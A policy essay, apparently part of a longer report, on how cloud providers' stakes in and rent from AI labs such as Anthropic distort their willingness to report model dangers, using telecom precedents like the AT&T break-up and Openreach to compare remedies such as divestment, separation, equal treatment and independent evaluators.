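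The tests didn't catch everything. Soon after winning approval in New York, Bell Atlantic lost or mishandled large numbers of competitors' orders. It agreed in March 2000 to pay $3 million to the US Treasury, and New York's regulator ordered it to pay competitors another $10 million.

The promise of long-distance revenue seems to have helped. The economist Federico Mini compared the regional companies with GTE, another local monopoly, which also had to open its network but could already sell long distance. GTE was less cooperative in its negotiations with new competitors. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison because GTE and the regional companies had similar legal duties. However, GTE served more rural areas and may have differed in other ways.

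Hausman, Gregory Leonard and Gregory Sidak found that typical long-distance bills in New York and Texas fell by 8% to 11% after the regional companies entered the long-distance market, relative to similar states where they hadn't. Competitors' national share of local lines rose from about 4% at the end of 1999 to about 18% five years later. Many of those competitors rented the regional companies' networks at regulated prices, and their growth reversed after the FCC withdrew the most important of these rental arrangements.

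New products such as broadband gave the regional companies new ways to disadvantage competitors. A Georgia ruling, which MCI welcomed, barred BellSouth from withholding broadband from customers who chose another company for telephone calls. By 2006, two of the regional companies had bought AT&T and MCI, so the largest local networks and long-distance businesses were again under common ownership.

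### Openreach

British Telecom (BT) sold broadband to the public and also owned the lines its competitors needed. In 2005 the regulator, Ofcom, accepted BT's promise to put the local network in a separate division called Openreach, instead of referring BT for an investigation that could have led to a break-up. Openreach had to supply BT's competitors with the same products as BT's own retail business, at the same prices, within the same times and through the same ordering systems. A new board monitored compliance, and Openreach's managers earned bonuses based on Openreach's results instead of BT's.

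Competitors had installed their own equipment on roughly 200,000 of the network's lines by the end of 2005 and on more than 5 million three years later. But Ofcom had pushed down the price of renting a line shortly before Openreach began, so some of this growth would have happened without Openreach.

More competition on the same lines didn't necessarily give more people broadband. Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven compared local areas of Britain between 2005 and 2009 and found that competitors' use of BT's lines led to faster connections but had little lasting effect on how many people bought broadband. Areas with a competing cable network had more subscribers. In 2010 Robert Crandall, Jeffrey Eisenach and Robert Litan examined five countries that had separated their telephone networks, including Britain, and found no evidence that separation had increased investment or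 broadband use. However, most of the five had separated their networks only a few years earlier, and each had changed other policies at the same time.

Openreach's functional separation from BT was one of the strictest in the world, but its customers continued to complain about slow repairs and installations. Ofcom concluded in 2016 that Openreach still had an incentive to favour BT, which controlled its budget and strategy. In 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million because, mostly in 2013 and 2014, it had wrongly reduced the compensation Openreach owed competitors for delivering business lines late. BT also expected to pay those competitors about £300 million.

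In 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own staff and a mostly independent board. BT still owns it and sets its overall budget. Ofcom had considered requiring BT to sell Openreach but thought a sale would be slow and costly, partly because of BT's large pension obligations.

Fibre connections that run all the way to the building reached about 3% of British homes in 2017 and 69% in 2024, so legal separation doesn't seem to have stopped Openreach from investing. But separation may have contributed little to this growth, because new competitors were building their own fibre networks and Ofcom gave Openreach more freedom to set prices for fibre than for old copper lines.

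### How well the comparison fits AI

Most telephone customers had only one local line available, while Anthropic buys compute from several companies. A cloud provider that treats a lab badly can lose future business, a much smaller risk for BellSouth. Competition may also make permanent rules unnecessary. Even in telecom, the FCC is now removing some protections. TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026) reports that the FCC abolished the process that let interconnected companies object to a carrier's short-term network changes, though carriers must still announce them. A rule for compute could expire when shortages ease or a provider's share falls below a set level.

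The Chicago argument about foreclosure assumes that a supplier can choose its own price. Telephone companies often couldn't, because regulators set it, and this gave them more reason to provide poor service to rivals. A cloud provider can usually charge more, so it would probably damage rivals less often than the telecom cases suggest. But once a lab has signed a ten-year contract, the provider may not be able to raise the price much, and it could again have more reason to provide poor service.

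Telephone lines are also easier to compare than computing clusters. BT could promise every customer the same line and installation time, but Anthropic and Google's own researchers may want different chips, networks and delivery dates. Equal treatment would therefore be hard to define for the whole contract, but it would be easier to check particular facts, such as how many days late each customer's chips arrived and how often they failed.

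Financing may be the biggest obstacle to copying the AT&T break-up. AT&T had built its network with income from customers who had few alternatives, and the settlement mostly divided equipment that already existed. Much of the compute that AI labs have ordered isn't built yet, and labs are paying for it partly with money from their suppliers. Separating cloud and AI businesses could therefore reduce the amount of compute built, as well as change who controls it. The size of that reduction can't be estimated from the telecom evidence.

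Any legal boundary risks becoming outdated because the technology changes quickly. A rule that separated renting chips from providing AI models could be hard to apply to a cloud provider that tunes a customer's model and runs it automatically, since that provider does some of both. The FCC's first boundary between communications and computing was obsolete almost immediately, while its second lasted much longer because it depended less on how the technology worked. A rule based on who sells a model to the public might last longer than one based on kinds of chips or software.

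Telecom regulation also offers little guidance on suppliers that stay silent about dangers. AT&T competed with Litton and MCI but had no stake in their success. It exaggerated the risks of competitors' equipment, and regulators handled that reasonably well through public standards and independent testing. They didn't have to deal with a supplier that might lose billions of dollars on its shares in a customer by reporting a danger. Functional or legal separation wouldn't remove that reason to stay silent. If Amazon moved its data centres into a separate company but kept both that company and its Anthropic shares, Amazon as a whole would lose just as much from an honest report.

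## Which remedies fit which part of the conflict

Amazon would lose the same amount by reporting honestly on Anthropic whether it ran its data centres as a division or as a subsidiary. To change Amazon's behaviour, a remedy has to change what Amazon stands to gain or lose, or give the decision to someone else. In the earlier formula, a provider acts when q × h is greater than c − g, where q is the chance of a serious danger, h is the provider's loss from having stayed silent, c is the rent and share value it would give up by acting, and g is its own model's gain. Most remedies change only one or two of these terms.

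### Limits on owning the labs

Anthropic already has two mild ownership rules: non-voting shares and caps on Amazon's and Google's stakes. Without votes, a provider can't remove a director who wants to delay a model, but it would still lose as much as a voting shareholder if the delay lowered the value of its shares. A cap limits how much a provider can lose, but not if the provider can waive it, as Amazon and Google can.

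If the provider sold all its shares, its loss on them would drop out of both c and h, since it would no longer lose money when a report or a disaster brings the share price down. The table shows the effect, using the earlier numbers. The suspension column comes from the invented example. The other two columns assume a holding worth $232 billion, like Amazon's in early December, which falls by 1% if the provider reports the lab. If the provider stays silent and harm follows, the holding falls by 20% when everyone blames the lab, or by 2% when the harm is hard to trace.

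| Rule | Suspends for a month if the chance is above | Reports a traceable danger if the chance is above | Reports a hard-to-trace danger if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11% | 4.6% | 33% |
| Provider sells its shares | 7.5% | Always reports | Always reports |
| Provider gives up its rival model | 16% | 4.8% | 35% |
| Provider does both | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Society's threshold | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

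If a provider that reports too little sold its shares in the lab and nothing else changed, it would report too much, because it would no longer lose money on the shares but would still gain $0.10 billion from customers who switched to its own model. The penalty for a false alarm would then have to be about $154 million, nearly twice the earlier figure, for the provider's reporting to match what is best for society.

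A small stake might work better than none. With these numbers, a provider that kept between 1% and 2% of the lab would report at roughly society's threshold, because its loss on the shares would cancel most of its gain from the lab's customers. No legislator could set a cap that precisely, since the right figure changes with the share price and the quality of the provider's model. Still, the example suggests that a low cap would be more sensible than a total ban for a provider that still sells models.

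A different ownership rule would let each provider invest in only one lab. This would barely change the suspension threshold, but a provider with one investment would have less to protect when it reported a flaw that several labs' models share. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests a related ban on chip designers investing in AI developers. That ban would stop Nvidia from holding shares in either lab, although Nvidia knows less than a cloud provider about what the labs do with its chips.

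### The attempt to make Google sell

The US Justice Department once tried to impose such a sale, for reasons unrelated to safety. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. That November the department and a group of states asked him to bar Google from owning any interest in search rivals or in rival AI products that answer users' queries, which would have forced Google to sell its shares in Anthropic.

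PYMNTS's *DOJ* reports that Anthropic, in which Google had by then invested $3 billion, asked the court in February 2025 to let Google keep its AI investments. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), Anthropic argued that a forced sale would depress the lab's value, make it harder to develop new products and so help its much larger rivals.

The department gave up the idea a month later. The US Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) said that evidence gathered since November pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space." The department asked for advance notice of new investments because it still worried that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and his ruling left its existing AI stakes unchanged.

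The case provides little evidence about divestment as a safety remedy, because nobody asked the court to consider whether Google would report a danger at Anthropic. Anthropic's objection is also weaker now, because the company has since raised $81.3 billion in its listing and would survive the loss of an investor.

But Amazon and Google now have far more to sell. At early December's share price, their shares in Anthropic were worth about $445 billion, more than five times what the listing raised. They would probably need years to sell them without pushing the price down, during which they would be especially reluctant to report bad news. Most of the shares would also gain votes if unaffiliated buyers bought them, though not enough to outvote the founders.

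Any ownership rule would need to define carefully what counts as ownership. A rule that counted only voting shares would not cover Amazon or Google at all, and one that excluded convertible notes would leave out more than a third of Amazon's financial interest.

### Taking the models away from the cloud

Business separation removes g, the gain from a rival's trouble. Its best-known recent advocate is Khan, who later chaired the FTC when it began its study of the AI partnerships. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), she argues that a company that runs a platform and sells its own goods there has a conflict of interest, and that American law used to deal with this by limiting which businesses the company could enter. She thinks rules about conduct generally leave the source of the problem in place and require more supervision than regulators can manage.

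Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to AI by proposing to separate cloud computing from the businesses that run on it, including AI models. A cloud provider would then sell capacity to everyone, much as a power company sells electricity. It couldn't favour its own models because it wouldn't have any. They think it would also work harder to improve its cloud if it couldn't rely on its other products. They point out that such a rule is easy to check, because a company breaks it simply by being in the forbidden business.

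One of their examples, the Hepburn Act of 1906, is closer to the AI labs' situation than the AT&T break-up. Lawmakers wanted railways to serve all shippers equally, so the Act stopped railways from carrying the products of companies in which they had a stake, with an exception for one commodity. A similar rule for compute would let Amazon host Anthropic or own part of it, but not both. This would address both Amazon's shares in Anthropic and the rent it collects for compute. But if Amazon kept the shares, Anthropic would have to find another host for its largest workloads.

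The Open Markets Institute, in *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, proposes making the dominant technology companies divest their cloud businesses, which a dedicated regulator would then regularly audit and stress-test. Kim and Widder (2025), in *‘Big Cloud’ is Building Power via Pervasive Investments*, want the same split and stress that a few well-known stakes are only part of the problem. They found that more than half of the deals Amazon, Google and Microsoft invested in had no other investor, and that most were far smaller than the deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule aimed at frontier labs would miss the startups in these smaller deals, some of which may develop dangerous models later. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator also proposes separation as a central remedy for conflicts of interest in the cloud, according to The American Prospect.

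The effect of a spin-off on safety depends on who keeps the Anthropic stake. If AWS became independent and the rest of Amazon kept both Nova and the stake, AWS's only conflict would be the rent Anthropic pays it. If AWS kept the stake but not Nova, it would lose its reason to over-report but keep its reason to stay silent, which is why the thresholds in the table's third row are higher than today's. A spin-off would normally give Amazon's shareholders stock in both companies. The research on Moody's suggests that common owners can still affect a judgement, though an AWS manager whose pay depended on AWS would have less reason to care about Anthropic's share price.

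No ownership or separation rule removes the rent a supplier earns from a lab. In the example, a pure supplier would still suspend a lab only above 12.5%. That threshold falls to about 1% if a shortage lets the supplier rent nearly all the chips to someone else, and rises to about 42% if the chips stand idle while the supplier keeps paying for the data centre. So a break-up that worked well in a shortage could, a few years later, leave regulators with an enforcer that is very reluctant to suspend labs.

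Congress came closest to a general rule of this kind with the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, which would have forced the largest online platforms out of businesses that conflicted with running the platform. A House committee approved it, but the full House never voted on it.

### The case against separation

The best argument against separation is that the labs might not exist in their present form if such a rule had applied from the start. Cloud companies paid for much of the early research when few other investors would put billions of dollars into unprofitable laboratories. According to Kim and Widder, Microsoft alone invested about $14 billion in OpenAI. The cloud companies also supplied computing capacity that no ordinary investor could have provided. A ban in 2019 might have left Google and Microsoft as the only companies with frontier models, accountable only to themselves.

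This argument is much stronger for the next lab than for Anthropic. A listed company with more than $200 billion in cash and new capital can find other investors, but a startup that needs chips next year may not be able to. A rule could let providers fund young labs, then require them to reduce their stakes to a low cap within a few years of the lab's listing. Until then, providers would still have a reason to stay silent, but the labs would probably also be less dangerous.

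Competition between suppliers is another reason to hesitate. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025) gives Amazon 29% of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, and compares the industry to banking and air travel, which governments regulate heavily. Those shares are high, but no provider is close to the dominance AT&T once had, and SpaceX became a major supplier to Anthropic within months. Khan describes investors avoiding startups that might compete with a dominant platform, as happened in online retail and social media. Investors have done roughly the opposite in AI, where Anthropic reached a value of over a trillion dollars while competing with the cloud providers that host it.

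Competition protects labs better than it protects the public, though. A lab that can choose among several hosts is safer from a hostile one, but it can also leave a host that scrutinizes it. Part of the problem in Gujarat was that the factories had many auditors to choose from.

Separation could also deprive the public of an informed check on labs' models. Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release. They had access to the model, and their experience building models probably helped them test it. Rivalry gave Amazon a commercial reason to look, at no cost to taxpayers. A cloud company that only rented out chips might never have tried. One finding is limited evidence, especially when experts dispute its seriousness, but it is the clearest known case of a provider finding a weakness in a lab's model after the lab's own testing.

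In a statement as an FTC commissioner, Ferguson objected more broadly, warning that a rush to regulate AI could "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle" or drive it to hostile countries. He didn't distinguish between a break-up and a one-page disclosure form, though the form would be very unlikely to drive developers abroad.

I think these points outweigh the case for breaking up the big clouds immediately on safety grounds alone. Someone who also worries about prices, political power or the resilience of the internet might reasonably disagree. For safety, it is probably better to keep the provider as a source of information but have someone else make the judgments.

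### Equal treatment, information barriers and recusal

Conduct rules restrict what companies do without breaking them up. Under an equal-treatment rule, a provider could keep its own model but would have to offer rival labs the same access and prices as its own team. Narechania and Sitaraman call such rules second-best for this purpose, because regulators have to audit particular decisions or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to report a platform they depend on. But the two see equal treatment as a useful addition to separation, because a cloud company with no models of its own could still favour one customer over another.

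Equal treatment reduces only part of g. It can stop Google from giving a suspended lab's chips to the Gemini team, but the lab's customers could still choose Gemini. It also doesn't address a provider that stays silent to protect its shares.

The European Union may soon apply rules of this kind to AWS and Azure. In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the European Commission says that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when businesses choose a cloud. If the Commission designates the two services as gatekeepers, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply. Stan reported in early October that the decision was in draft. Pritchard's *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (2026) reports that two unnamed sources told Reuters the designation was coming, but the Commission still hadn't confirmed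 it on 6 December.

Foo explains in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech "gatekeeper" rules* that the gatekeeper obligations would include limits on self-preferencing and requirements for interoperability and data portability. The Digital Markets Act also bars gatekeepers from using business customers' private data to compete with them, which could stop Amazon from using data on Claude's sales to plan its own Nova models. But the Act's ban on self-preferencing mainly covers rankings, and its duty to offer fair access terms applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, not clouds. The Act may therefore have little effect on who gets the newest chips. In November 2025, the Commission opened a separate investigation into whether the existing obligations suit the cloud sector.

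The proposed designation does not cover Google Cloud or SpaceX. The cloud rules would therefore not apply to Google, whose model competes most closely with Claude among the providers, or to SpaceX, which claims a right to take its machines back.

Britain has chosen a gentler approach. In July 2025 an independent group within the CMA recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft had "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the regulator impose rules on them. The CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to prioritize those investigations, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. It relied instead on promises from both companies to cut egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud, and to make their services work better with others. Tech Policy Press points out that the promises aren't binding. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* said that the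 board would review progress in six months, around the end of September. The regulator also planned to investigate Microsoft's business software, starting in May and taking up to nine months, so a decision could come in early 2027.

Cheaper switching has a mixed effect on safety. It protects a lab from a provider that wants to harm it, but it also gives the provider more reason to fear losing the lab, which raises c. The EU's Data Act, which bans switching charges from 12 January 2027, will have both effects, but they are likely to be small for Anthropic because its minimum-spend commitments restrict it far more than egress fees do.

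The British decision also involved a recusal. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, used to run Amazon's British business, and the CMA noted that he took no part in the board's decision. Recusal works well when someone else can take the conflicted person's place. A whole company can't recuse itself, but it can keep staff with a conflict out of a decision. Amazon, for example, could let its security researchers send findings straight to an outside body, without approval from the people who sell compute, build Nova or manage the Anthropic investment.

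Such a barrier would reduce the weight of both c and g, since the researchers neither earn the rent nor gain the customers. It is cheap and wouldn't require anyone to sell anything. It is weakest at the top because the chief executive answers for every part of the business and can cut the researchers' budget. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the barrier was real.

### A procedure for safety complaints

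The remaining remedies control what happens when the provider has a complaint, rather than trying to make it impartial. Most could start through contracts before any law required them.

A provider that found a serious problem would send the same written report to the lab and to a neutral body on the same day. The report would describe the tests, the evidence and the harm the provider feared. Telling both at once would stop a provider from warning the lab privately and then taking no further action. It would also raise h, because the provider couldn't later claim it hadn't known.

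A provider could avoid this rule by not testing the models it sells, so it would also need a duty to run a standard set of tests on each one and keep the results available to auditors.

With each report, the provider would disclose its stake in the lab, its revenue from the lab and its competing products. Disclosure takes almost no effort and helps readers decide how much checking the report needs, but it doesn't change the provider's incentives. Readers might also dismiss a true warning because it came from a rival, so disclosure works best when someone also repeats the tests.

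Outside review would be the main defence against over-reporting. If a reviewer caught nine out of ten false complaints before they led to a restriction, the provider's expected gain from making one would fall from $100 million to $10 million. But a neutral body might need several days to repeat a test, so review would need an exception for flaws that attackers are already using.

Finally, the law could protect a provider that reports in good faith. In 2015 Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats under set procedures. Similar protection would lower c by removing the legal risk. It would matter more for suspensions than for reports, because American antitrust law already protects sincere reports. The protection should exclude reckless reports, because protecting them would make over-reporting worse.

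The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would address part of this problem by protecting workers from retaliation for reporting AI dangers. It could help an Amazon engineer whose managers didn't want a danger reported, but it wasn't written to protect Amazon itself. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

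| Remedy | Effect on the threshold | What it leaves | Main cost | Support and opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | None | Everything | Very little | Already in Anthropic's contracts |
| Sale of stakes, or a low cap | Removes or shrinks share losses in c and h | Rent and rival model | Enormous share sales; less money for young labs | US Department of Justice proposed a sale in 2024 and dropped it; Anthropic opposed it |
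| Ban on stakes in rival labs | Cuts g slightly | Most of c and g | Labs lose some investors | AI Now Institute suggests a related ban for chip designers |
| Cloud without models | Removes g | Rent, and shares unless they go too | Disruption; the loss of a skilled tester | Narechania and Sitaraman, Kim and Widder and Open Markets Institute in favour; Ferguson wary of hasty rules |
| Equal treatment | Cuts the part of g that comes from chips and rankings | Shares, rent and customers who switch | Constant auditing | The EU is moving this way for AWS and Azure; second-best for Narechania and Sitaraman |
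| Barriers and recusal | Reduce the weight of c and g | Pressure from top executives | Hard to verify | The EU's Digital Markets Act has a narrow version for customers' data |
| Same-day notice to a neutral body | Raises h | Providers that avoid testing | A small expert staff | Close to the reporting role that Heim and colleagues propose |
| Outside review, with stakes disclosed | Cuts g from false complaints | Silence | Days of delay | Heim and colleagues want more scrutiny of close partners |
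| Good-faith protection | Removes legal risk from c | Shares, rent and rival model | May shelter careless reports | Congress did something similar for cyber threats |

Same-day notice, disclosure and outside review together are the least burdensome way to address both silence and exaggeration. They would do little to deter a provider with Amazon's stake from staying silent about a danger nobody could trace, because its silence would probably not be discovered. A low cap on the provider's shareholding would help in that case.

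### Giving the job to evaluators inside the labs

Governments could also put independent evaluators inside the labs instead of relying on providers to notice dangers. An evaluator with full access could read a model's transcripts, examine how the lab trained it and test versions no customer has seen. A company that rents out chips normally can't do any of this. Outside evaluators such as METR and Transluce have already helped reveal incidents with less access.

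Such an evaluator would have no data-centre rent to lose and no rival model to sell, and could promise to hold no shares. It could still depend on the lab for fees, access or future jobs. Suppose an evaluator would lose $5 million of work by reporting its client, and $50 million in later business if people learned that it had kept quiet before a disaster. It would report only if it put the chance of the larger loss above 10%. That threshold is much like the one for a cloud provider with billions at stake, because it depends on the ratio of the two losses and not on their size. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a fund that all the large labs had to support could help by paying the evaluators, assigning them at random and having others repeat some of their tests.

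Rotating auditors would be harder at AI labs than in Gujarat, because few people can judge a frontier model, while hundreds of engineers could measure smoke from a textile plant. A new auditor might also need months to learn a lab's systems. Long appointments let auditors build that knowledge, but also friendships with the lab's staff.

Evaluators also see only the systems a lab chooses to show them, and the lab might leave out a training run by mistake or on purpose. The provider could detect this from its billing records if the lab had used far more compute than it declared. Keeping and sharing those records takes little judgement about safety, so the provider's conflict of interest matters less there. Someone also has to be able to stop a lab that ignores a warning, which evaluators can't do because they don't control the lab's computers.

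That suggests dividing the work. Evaluators would look for dangers inside the lab, providers would supply records and any findings of their own, and a public body would decide whether to restrict a model. If the body ordered a suspension, the provider would carry it out. The provider would then need courage only to submit its own findings. This arrangement depends on the public body being competent and reasonably independent, which isn't certain when officials are already quarrelling with a lab.

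### Fable 5 and SpaceX under different rules

If Amazon had sold its Anthropic shares before June 2026, the Fable 5 recall would probably still have happened. Amazon would have had less reason to keep quiet, so Jassy might have been even more willing to call. The report would also have looked more suspicious, because the best evidence that Amazon wasn't trying to sabotage Anthropic is how much it had to lose. A sale would have removed that evidence, while Amazon would still have had its competing Nova models on the market.

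Separating AWS from Nova would have reduced the suspicion of sabotage but not ended it, because AWS would still have earned fees from selling OpenAI's models to customers who left Claude. It might also have meant that nobody at AWS tested Fable. Attackers could then have found the bypass before the authorities heard of it, though that might not have mattered if the bypass was minor, a point on which Anthropic and the officials disagreed.

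The complaints procedure would have changed more, because CAISI would have had Amazon's evidence from the start and could have spent a few days comparing Fable with other models. Officials would have had a poor case for withdrawing Fable from everyone if CAISI had found, as Anthropic later did, that weaker models could do the same things. But if CAISI had found that the bypass gave access to Mythos's more dangerous abilities, Anthropic would have struggled to justify refusing to pause.

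But a rule for providers doesn't bind the government, and Lutnick could have sent the same letter without waiting for CAISI. The procedure would have prevented the recall only if officials had also been required to give written reasons and to wait for a test unless there had been an attack. Any administration would resist that restriction on its export-control powers.

SpaceX is a harder case for most of these remedies. A ban on owning labs would change nothing, because SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic. A rule separating compute from models would remove its incentive to take chips back from Anthropic for Grok, provided that Musk didn't control both companies afterwards, but SpaceX could still drop Anthropic for a customer who paid more.

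Outside review would make SpaceX much more believable when it cites safety as its reason for ending a contract, as the earlier example with an arbitrator showed. However, SpaceX can also leave without giving a reason, so a rule that applied only to safety exits would encourage it to call every exit commercial. A better rule would require any provider that ends a large contract with a frontier lab, whatever its reason, to give the neutral body any evidence of danger it holds or state in writing that it has none. SpaceX could still take its chips back, and the lab's next host would be less likely to take on a danger that SpaceX had not disclosed.
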